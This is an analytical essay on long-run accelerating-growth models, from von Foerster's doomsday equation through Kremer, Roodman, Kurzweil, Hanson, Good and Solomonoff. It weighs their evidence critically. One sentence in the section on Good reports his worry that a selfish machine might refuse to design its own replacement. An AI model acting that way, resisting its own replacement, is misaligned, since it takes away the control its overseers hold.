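The year 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, which has passed. A month earlier the world's population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The 1960 paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, but with doomsday moved to 2032 and the other numbers unchanged, its formula would still give far too many people today, about 33 billion.

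The growth rate fell below the formula's well before the population did. In the 1960s the population grew about 2.0 percent a year, faster than the formula's 1.6 percent. In the 1980s it grew 1.8 percent a year, below the formula's 2.4 percent. The earlier lead kept the total above the curve for some years, and Umpleby's list of *Papers on World Population* includes a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula stopped being accurate around 1993. A total can evidently stay close to a hyperbola for a decade or two after its growth has stopped accelerating, so a good fit to the latest total is poor evidence that the acceleration continues.

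Von Foerster was probably not making a sincere forecast. The day he gave was his birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that using it was a joke. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not really expect an infinite population. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control like a thermostat that would hold families to a little over two children. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for such forecasts, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's resources limited it.

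The failed date shows that the curve did not continue as claimed, but it is little evidence about the previous two thousand years, on which the view that acceleration is as old as humanity depends. The weak part of the 1960 paper's support for that view is its explanation, since "coalitions" could mean almost anything.

### More people, more inventors

Kremer's argument relies on inventors instead of coalitions. It combines two assumptions. The first is that using an idea doesn't make it less useful to others, so an invention takes the same effort to make whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people.

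The second assumption comes from Malthus. When better technology raises the food supply, people have more surviving children, until income per person falls back to where it was. Technology therefore sets the size of the population. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less food than the last, but if land's share of output is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology still supports about 3 percent more people.

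Together these assumptions produce the population loop, in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. Population grows at the rate *gp*/(1 − *α*), where *p* is population, *g* is each person's research productivity and 1 − *α* is land's share. This is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to 1, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

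Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. He began with *Homo erectus* because he reasoned that the model should apply to a species that invents tools. His table starts with 125,000 people and a growth rate of about 0.0003 percent a year. By 5000 BC there were 5 million people and the rate was 0.03 percent. The rate passed 0.4 percent after 1750 and 2 percent in the 1960s. There were long interruptions, including the Black Death and the wars of the early seventeenth century, when the population did not grow for 50 years.

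Across 37 periods, the yearly growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Leaving out everything before 200 BC hardly changed the slope (0.54), so the result does not depend on guesses about the Stone Age.

The case depends on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, which supplied Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900. They wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer worried that historians might have used their own theories to fill gaps in the record. But he thought McEvedy and Jones's theory would have biased the figures against his argument, because they expected population to jump after a great invention and then level off. The researcher Ben Garfinkel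 has since argued that the early figures are too unreliable to support the case.

Kremer's calculations imply that technological growth accelerated historically because the number of inventors was growing. If the acceleration came only from inventions making further inventions easier, whatever the size of the population, then φ in Sandberg's equation, which measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more, would have to be above 1. Kremer calculated that φ would have to be about 4 to reproduce the population record without any effect of population. Each doubling of technology would then make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate. He concluded that φ is at most 1, which means that technology would grow exponentially at best with a constant number of inventors.

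The loop also helps to explain why incomes stayed flat for so long while, on this view, technology was accelerating. Early improvements were slow enough for births to keep pace, so they led to more people at the same standard of living. Income per person rose steadily only once technology improved faster than any population could grow. On this account, the income growth that economic historians date to the nineteenth century does not need a separate cause, because the older acceleration would eventually produce it. The same model predicts that population growth will later slow, because people with high incomes have fewer children.

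### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Kremer argued that more people can mean more invention without the most populous countries being the most advanced, because ideas cross borders. China and India were poor for most of the twentieth century despite their large populations. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it could use technology from the whole world and had the education and institutions to do so. The fair comparison is between populations that could not learn from one another at all.

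The end of the last Ice Age provided a test of the loop. Melting ice raised the sea and covered the land bridges that had linked the continents and some nearby islands. Africa, Europe and Asia remained one region, which Kremer called the Old World, while the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, were cut off. All five regions started with much the same Stone Age technology. Larger regions could feed more people, so the loop should have run faster in them.

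By about 1500, just before regular contact resumed, the regions ranked in technology as the model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia lived by hunting and gathering, and those of Tasmania did so with fewer tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. *More people, more ideas* (Collins, 2011) notes that population is a measure of technology in a Malthusian world, and that the larger regions also had more people per square kilometre. The higher density suggests that their inhabitants had learned to get more out of each piece of land, whereas a big region would have more people than a small one under almost any theory.

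This is probably the best evidence that population causes invention, because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to doubtful numbers, but it covers only five cases. The Old World also had more kinds of plants and animals suitable for farming, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of its size. Accounts of Tasmanian technology are disputed, particularly the old claim that Tasmanians could not make fire.

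Pacific islands provide roughly similar cases. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* compares islands around the time of early contact with Europeans and finds that those with small populations had simpler tools for getting food from the sea. Two earlier statistical tests found no such relationship, but they used continental populations and did not measure contact between groups. A small group with many neighbours may share in the inventions of a large one. The Oceania study supports Kremer's mechanism, though it compares tools at one date and does not measure whether larger populations were improving theirs faster.

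### Roodman's model of world output

Population is a poor measure of progress once people start to have fewer children and earn more. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is a better measure for recent centuries. DeLong (1998) estimated it going back a million years. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, constructed a new series and fitted a model of accelerating growth to it. He described the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) and for specialists in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), a technical paper he wrote in June 2020 and posted to a public archive in May 2026.

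His main series for output runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices. The starting figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, roughly the minimum needed to survive. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series is largely a population estimate multiplied by a nearly constant income. Roodman's results for those millennia are therefore not independent of Kremer's.

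In the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, which Roodman estimates at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and shortens the doubling time by about a third. An exponent of zero would mean exponential growth. The estimate is eleven standard errors above zero, so if the data are roughly right, growth over the whole period was much faster than exponential.

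Earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data points. Roodman added chance, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes output, which then affects growth for centuries. When he ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, the simulated histories differed enormously. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. The model fit the historical record very well, with actual output staying mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

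In Roodman's model, starting from the output of 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that chance would make such an explosion avoidable. The median year for the explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years.

The 2047 date looks early given recent growth. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling took 68 percent as long as the one before, as the exponent implies, the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and output would reach infinity around 2060. On a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it grew an average of about 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019.

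Roodman found this discrepancy himself. He fitted the model only to data up to a certain date, used it to simulate the next period, and checked where the real figure fell among the simulated outcomes. When he used data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile, far higher than earlier history suggested. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the growth before them. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. He took the three high results in a row as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

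That is a serious concession, because Roodman has made the best statistical case for a single curve. On his graph of the last 12,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle ripples on a straight line. But both axes are logarithmic, which makes even a large, century-long departure from the line look small. Roodman's results support a general tendency for growth to accelerate as the economy gets larger, but they do not show that this tendency was enough to produce the Industrial Revolution when it happened.

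### Why the theory produces infinity

Roodman's equation predicts infinite output, which is impossible, but he argues that standard economic theory leads to the same result. The growth model for which Robert Solow won a Nobel prize treats output as the product of labour, capital and technology. It predicts steady growth because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the economy does. In practice, richer societies spend more on research, and once the model includes that spending, it produces steady growth only in rare cases.

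Roodman shows why with an economy that begins with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest enough to raise every input to 2. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the quality of technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold, and in the third generation it would grow 49-fold.

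Nothing in the example becomes infinite, because each generation takes a certain amount of time. Output becomes infinite only when the equations let people invent, spread and adopt improvements in infinitely small steps with no delay. Roodman argues that real delays would prevent this, but output could still become enormous, and he considers artificial intelligence the most likely route. When he modelled an economy that uses up natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed.

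He therefore reads 2047 as a sign of instability. A system whose growth rate rises with its size tends to move away from any steady path, either up or down, and he thinks the range of plausible futures is wider than two centuries of fairly regular growth suggest. That regularity is still a problem for his view, because income per person in the United States has grown about 1.7 percent a year since 1820 even though the economy has become much larger. He admits that the recent slowdown may be permanent or a pause of a century or so, and that we cannot tell which from the data.

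### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil extends the curve back past the first humans to the origin of life. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution, biological or technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Once DNA could record successful designs, living things evolved faster. Brains and hands then made tools possible, and people now use computers to design better computers. Each stage takes less time than the one before because it starts with better methods.

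Kurzweil has estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. But a quantity whose yearly gain doubles every ten years is growing exponentially, so this figure doesn't by itself describe an acceleration in the strict sense.

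In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil plotted major events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, by how long ago each happened and how long it took for the next to follow. The gaps shrink toward the present, and with both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. One version of the chart uses 27 milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled.

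Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who models long-run history, reanalysed this list in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025). He found that a hyperbola fits the pace of milestones much better than the exponential Kurzweil had described, accounting for 99.9 percent of the variation rather than 28 percent. In year *t*, the hyperbola gives 2.054/(2029 − *t*) milestones per year, which is about one per century around 1829, one per thousand years in the first century AD and one per billion years two billion years ago. Each gap between milestones lasts about half the time remaining until 2029, just as each doubling of population took half the time remaining on von Foerster's curve.

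### Whether the choice of milestones makes the curve

People who draw up lists of milestones know much more about recent events than distant ones, and they divide recent history more finely. Modis's last three milestones fall 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000. Near the start of his list, a billion years pass between the first complex cells and the first multicellular life. An observer with equally good records of both periods might find many more turning points in that billion years.

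The design of the chart makes this worse. If an event happened a million years ago, the gap between it and the next event on the list must be shorter than a million years. No point can therefore lie above the line where the gap equals the time since the event. A list that includes a few events from each scale of time, such as the last hundred years, the last thousand and the last ten thousand, will produce a series of points just below that line, whatever the true pace of change was. François Meyer, a French forerunner, used only four dates in 1947: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40 percent of the one before. They fit a simple law of acceleration, but other dates would have been just as defensible.

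A fit of 99.9 percent also means little here. The pace of milestones on Modis's list varies by a factor of more than 100 million, from a gap of 6 billion years to one of 45 years. If each gap were a random share of the time remaining, between a fifth and four fifths, a hyperbola would still usually account for more than 99 percent of the variation, because the scatter is tiny compared with that range.

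Korotayev's best reply is that a second list of turning points gives almost the same answer. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled 20 turning points in Moscow while Modis was working in Geneva. Neither knew of the other, and they shared no sources. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists and Modis on Western ones. Only one event, the origin of life about 4 billion years ago, has a closely matching name and date in both lists. Yet Panov's list gives a hyperbola that ends in 2027, and Modis's list gives one that ends in 2029.

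This makes it unlikely that either author adjusted his list to get the curve. But both were looking back from about the year 2000 and knew recent history best, so they probably shared a bias toward seeing recent events as more important. Each also had a good deal of freedom in deciding what counts as one event. A single item on Modis's list covers the invention of zero and decimals, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, which are centuries apart. Counting them separately would change the pace for the whole period.

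The population record is better evidence than milestone charts, because a count of people does not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important. The charts add little to that record for the human period, but they are nearly the only evidence for earlier periods. The claim that acceleration goes back to the origin of life therefore has much weaker support than the claim that it goes back to early farming.

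### The singular date as a turning point

Korotayev accepts that the curve is real but disagrees with Kurzweil about where it leads. He sees no reason to expect technology to develop many orders of magnitude faster after the singular date. He thinks the date more probably marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will begin a long decline. An inflection point is one of the meanings of "singularity" on Sandberg's list.

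Population is a precedent for the pattern changing well before the date in the formula. Its curve was heading for the same few years, but its growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, more than half a century earlier.

The milestone formula is now close to its limit. It gives a rate of about one milestone a year in December 2026 and four a year by mid-2028, each supposedly as important as the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing. Changes of that size could hardly spread around the world before the next one arrived, so even someone who accepts every point on the chart should expect the rate to fall below the formula's very soon.

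## The case that growth speeds up in separate steps

Roodman's single curve fits the nineteenth century poorly, when output grew much faster than earlier history suggested. The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has accelerated only in such bursts. In his view, the world economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time, then switches to a much faster steady rate, which lasts until the next switch. He calls each steady period a growth mode and finds three in human history: hunting, farming and industry.

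### Several exponentials in place of one hyperbola

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted a model of this idea to estimates of world output over two million years. Roodman notes that earlier studies of such a long span had used population. The figures here come from Hanson's May 2000 revision.

Most of Hanson's 54 data points come from DeLong, who had to infer output for the period before anyone measured it. DeLong noticed that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, world population grew faster when people were richer. On the Equitable Growth website, he estimates that each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 of extra income per person. If the same link held in earlier times, population estimates can give a rough income per person for any period, and so a rough total output. For the time before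 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced three old population estimates with two newer ones of about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

Hanson then looked for the formula that best fit the whole series. The best hyperbola missed the data by 10 percent on average and reached infinity in 2004. A sum of four exponentials missed by 1.8 percent, and a more elaborate combination of three, which he prefers, missed by 1.7 percent.

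In such a sum, growth speeds up as a small, fast mode catches up with a large, slow one. Suppose a world has 4 million hunters, whose numbers hardly change, and 1,000 farmers, whose numbers double every 900 years. After 7,200 years there are 256,000 farmers, or 6 percent of all people, so the total population grows at 6 percent of the farmers' rate. After another 3,600 years the farmers outnumber the hunters, and the total grows at half the farmers' rate.

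The close fit is less impressive than it looks. Each exponential needs a size and a growth rate, so four of them need eight numbers. Hanson's preferred formula also has eight, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's needs three. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Hanson has no systematic measure of fit, which makes it hard to say whether the extra numbers improve the fit enough to justify including them. The errors in the data are also much larger than 2 percent. Garfinkel recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population still differed by up to 15 percent.

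### Why the industrial step has several dates

Hanson's two formulas agree about hunting and farming but not about industry.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest mode from | Doubling time, preferred formula | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
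| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The 58-year mode has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thinks it appears only because a plain sum makes each switch too abrupt, while the change to industry was gradual. For his preferred version he borrowed a formula that economists use to combine inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution. It joins an old mode of size *x* and a new mode of size *y* as

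(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *a* controls how much the two overlap. The economy's growth rate is then an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum, and a new mode one thousandth the size of the old one has about a thousandth of the weight. When *a* is large, a newcomer counts for almost nothing until it catches up, and then it takes over at once. When *a* is close to zero, size hardly matters.

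The best fit for the parameter that sets how sharply one growth mode replaces another was 2.4 for the switch to farming, which makes that switch sharp. For industry it was 0.094, a value so low that a new mode one thousandth the size of the old one already has 34 percent of the weight. Hanson argues that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so one way of life replaced the other. Farming and industry instead helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

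With so much overlap, the switch to industry takes centuries. On the fitted numbers, the growth rate had moved a tenth of the way from farming's rate to industry's by about 1806, and it reaches the halfway point in 2020 and nine tenths around 2234. The sum of exponentials splits the same change into two shifts, in 1730 and 1903. The same 54 data points could support any of these years as the date of the industrial step.

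Hanson announced a draft in March 2000 in a mailing-list post, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. Hal Finney (2000) replied that he had at first taken the draft's industrial date, which was then 2019, for a typing error. He asked whether farming still produced more than industry, and doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson answered that halfway through a transition the growth rate is only half its final value, so the 15-year doubling time of the previous half century was consistent with the model. He accepts in the paper that much of the non-farming economy must therefore belong to the "old" mode, and tentatively suggests that the new mode is specialised science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. This suggestion would fit well with Mokyr's account.

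The preferred formula has a poor record as a forecast. Hanson refitted both versions using only data up to 1900 and tested them on the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, but the preferred formula predicted only 22-fold. Since 2000, the preferred formula has overestimated growth. It predicted that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, while the sum predicted 2.4-fold and output actually doubled. DeLong's series, however, includes a fourfold allowance for better products since 1800, which he called "somewhat arbitrary". A similar allowance would raise actual growth since 2000 to about 2.3-fold, still well short of what a 6.3-year mode requires.

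### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson then asks how fast growth would be after another step like the earlier ones. In his preferred formula, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He also notes that before hunting, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and that the hunting mode grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks.

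He guesses when this might happen by counting how many times world output doubled in each mode. It doubled about 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more than nine times under industry, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Brain size doubled about 16 times before humans appeared, and the same number for industry would put the next mode in 2072. A different way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

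The change would come quickly once it began. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay forwarded by Finney (2004), Hanson imagines world growth rising from 6 percent in 2040 to 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

The precise figure of two weeks depends on the choice of formula. In the sum of exponentials, the shift to industrial growth happens in two smaller steps, and the same method gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years. Hanson's first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

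He also became more cautious. The May 2000 text concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The later text that Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth* says "could see" instead. The abstract of the later version describes the same two fits and says the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days.

### Whether two steps make a pattern

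Human history contains only two of these switches, and Brian Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, asks why anyone should expect them to form a coherent series. He suspects that people call them "phase shifts" to persuade themselves that the switches follow a simple law. Ege Erdil, a researcher who had made a forecast of this kind, replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. That is a fair argument for taking another step seriously, but it gives no reason to expect growth to speed up by a factor of 150 again. Karnofsky, who is sympathetic to the forecast, also sees no strong reason for the steps to follow a pattern, and treats Hanson's figures as a best guess in case they do.

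The hunting mode has the weakest support of the three. Its steady growth is inferred from the two early population figures and an estimate of about 4 million people in 10,000 BC. The March 2000 draft that Finney quotes used the older estimates, and its preferred formula had two modes before farming. One doubled every 1,367,000 years and the other every 130,000, with a step between them around 691,000 BC. When Hanson revised the early data, that step disappeared, but the farming and industry figures hardly changed. In *WEEK 2* (2026), a page of course readings, DeLong still introduces the longest-run figures to graduate students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

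The research group AI Impacts found some independent support for abrupt steps. It looked for times when world output doubled much faster than ever before, without first completing a doubling of intermediate length. This should not happen under smooth acceleration like von Foerster's, where each doubling takes about half as long as the last. The group found two apparent cases, the first between 4000 and 3000 BC. But it used the same kind of historical estimates, so an error in the population figures could produce a false jump.

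In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson tried to test the theory against archaeological evidence. He predicted that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it neared farming's full rate 5,000 years ago. He welcomed evidence that stone-tipped spears and settled villages had much older roots than researchers had thought. Such a slow acceleration is hard to reconcile with his own fit, in which the rise to farming's growth rate is only a tenth complete by about 6060 BC and nine tenths complete by about 3650 BC. If both a sharp switch and a very slow one count as confirmation, archaeological evidence is a weak test of the theory.

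The theory also doesn't explain in detail why steps happen. Hanson suggests that a faster mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size or density. Farming may have needed enough hunters, and industry enough farmers. But in the 2004 essay he admits that "we are still pretty ignorant about the causes of the previous transitions". Roodman finds separate steps plausible, but he has seen no simple set of equations that produces them.

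### Machine labour as the next cause

Hanson answers people who find the forecast absurd by arguing that a similar forecast before farming or industry would have seemed just as absurd. He restated the argument for a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), where he writes that it would be foolish either to be confident that every pattern will continue or to ignore the patterns we see.

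The article predicts that a new transition like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The shorter range would need a starting doubling time nearer the six years in his preferred formula.

Hanson also argues that the next jump should come from something that affects almost the whole economy, since improving one small sector would do little. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour would qualify. People could build such machines much faster than they can raise and train workers. Each machine worker would become cheaper as computers did, and a growing economy would spend more on improving computers. Hanson expected the first such machines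 to be computer copies of human brains. His argument works even if machines never become cleverer than people, a point on which he later disagreed with Yudkowsky.

A cause of this kind makes another step more believable, but it does not specifically imply a doubling time of two weeks. The 2000 paper says that formal models of machine labour give doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less". Hanson had also argued for a slower change in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), which suggested that historical trends might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half. He published that essay in the same month that he first announced the growth modes and put the next mode within about 50 years. When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile it with his own earlier view that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology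 as broad as the computer.

The 2008 article opens by saying that Hanson expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote in a blog post that this was put "a bit too boldly". His last draft had said that a change just as dramatic as those revolutions "may" come.

### Industry and AI as events of the same kind

Hanson calls the past switches singularities, so by his count the next would be at least the third. On this view, Shalizi is right that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity but wrong to treat it as the only one. Farming had already raised the growth rate by a larger factor than industry did, and an economy run by machine labour would be another singularity.

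This view implies much the same future as a single accelerating curve. Roodman points out that a series of steps also leads to a singularity if it continues. A mode that doubled every two weeks and lasted for eight doublings would be over in about four months. If each later mode were again 150 times as fast, the next would double every two or three hours, and infinitely many steps would fit before a finite date, as the doublings of a hyperbola do. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the series long before then.

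The two views differ more about the past. In von Foerster's formula, the growth rate doubles from 0.05 percent a year in AD 1 to 0.10 percent in AD 1000, while Hanson's preferred formula gives about 0.08 percent at both dates. On Hanson's view, growth did not accelerate for most of recorded history. By 1500 growth is rising in both formulas, to 0.19 percent in von Foerster's and 0.13 percent in Hanson's. The best period for telling them apart is therefore before 1500, when the records are poor.

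## The case that the decisive acceleration starts when machines do research

Von Foerster's curve and Hanson's steps describe growth that people produced. Some writers think this long record is of little use for understanding the acceleration that matters most, which begins only when machines take over improving machines. In their view, farmers, engineers and laboratory scientists all relied on the same kind of brain, whose abilities limited how fast anything could change. Several heads of AI companies now say this acceleration has started or is close. The idea that machines might produce better machines is older than the computer.

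### Butler's machines that make machines

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, sent a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published in 1859, to machinery. He took the lever as the ancestor of all machines and compared it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. He thought machines had advanced by "gigantic strides" while animals and plants had changed slowly.

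Butler thought machines evolved as animals did, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. In his account, the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. He expected machines to eventually succeed humanity, because people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves, and this power would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race".

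Butler also noticed that machinery was already "begetting machinery". He probably meant machine tools, such as lathes that cut parts for other lathes. But people still decided what to build, and he thought machines that could reproduce without human help were a very remote prospect.

Reproduction alone would give exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if each set of machine tools is better at making the next. Butler never wrote that each generation of machines would come sooner than the last. He came closest to describing a feedback loop when he observed that more men every day were devoting their lives to developing machines, but in that loop people did the developing.

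### Good's argument in steps

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, expected machines to improve the design of machines. An early version of his argument appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million of those years involved humans. Good inferred that a machine baby would cost many times as much as a machine lizard but would otherwise be within reach, and that a baby Newton would cost only a little more than an ordinary one. People could then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "explosive" progress to follow, by which he meant progress far faster than in any science before, and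 guessed that it would happen in 1978.

The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument is only a few sentences long, and some of the steps below are implied rather than stated.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
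3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design machines better than any human can.
4. People managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer could design an even better machine.
5. That machine would also be a better designer, so it could repeat the step, and so could its successors.
6. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

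Step 3 follows from the first two, at least if design does not depend on slow physical work such as building and testing prototypes. Step 4 is less secure, because a machine that designs better than people might work out its own design in a month instead of ten years and still be unable to find a better one.

The largest assumption, made between steps 5 and 6, is that each improvement is no harder than the last for the machine that has to make it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one 5 percent better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Each machine is a better designer than the one before and designs a better successor, as step 5 requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like this and that the steps not take longer and longer.

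In 1962, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. He also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. In a comment printed with the essay, an editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

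Unlike Butler, Good described a loop that could raise the growth rate itself. The loop would start only with a machine that surpassed all human designers, not with machines that helped them. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

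### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where AI research got its name, turned the idea into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He supposed that once a computer could solve problems about as well as a person, even if it did not surpass everyone, people would buy thousands of copies and set them to work on computer science.

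In the model, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers.

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

Under the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheap, and under the second, the cost of computing falls faster when the community is large. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173 so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years, as he thought researchers were doing in 1985. A community twice that size halves it in two years.

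He assumed that at the start, machines equal to the whole human community would cost $100 million, and that people would spend $10 million a year on them, so *R* is 0.1. Solving the equations gives these figures:

| Size of community | Years from start | Length of the last doubling | Time for computing cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 8.1 | 2.8 years | 1 year |
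| 8 | 9.6 | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.7 years | 3 months |
| 32 | 10.6 | 0.4 years | 6 weeks |

Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the community becomes infinite after about 11 years, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". Most of this growth comes from the machines' research on computing. If they worked on something else, the cost of computing would keep halving every four years, and the same spending would make the community only about 4.3 times as large in 11 years.

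Solomonoff estimated that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million in 2025, which puts the infinity point in 2036. Spending has a limited effect on this date. Ten times the budget would shorten the wait from 11 years to about four and a half, and a tenth of the budget would lengthen it to about 21.

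Cheap hardware would not be enough without suitable software, and Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem solving might take anywhere from one to 50 years. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had done well in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules for improving itself.

Solomonoff took the infinite community as a sign that the equations would fail near that date, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He thought a community that size might produce a century of inventions and discoveries, from relativity and the aeroplane to the digital computer, in a year. But even a hundredfold increase would require the cost of computing to fall by a factor of about 8,700, which would take 52 years at the 1985 rate. Each large fall in cost had depended on a new technology, such as the transistor or the integrated circuit.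 He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, we have only "a faith based on performance of the past".

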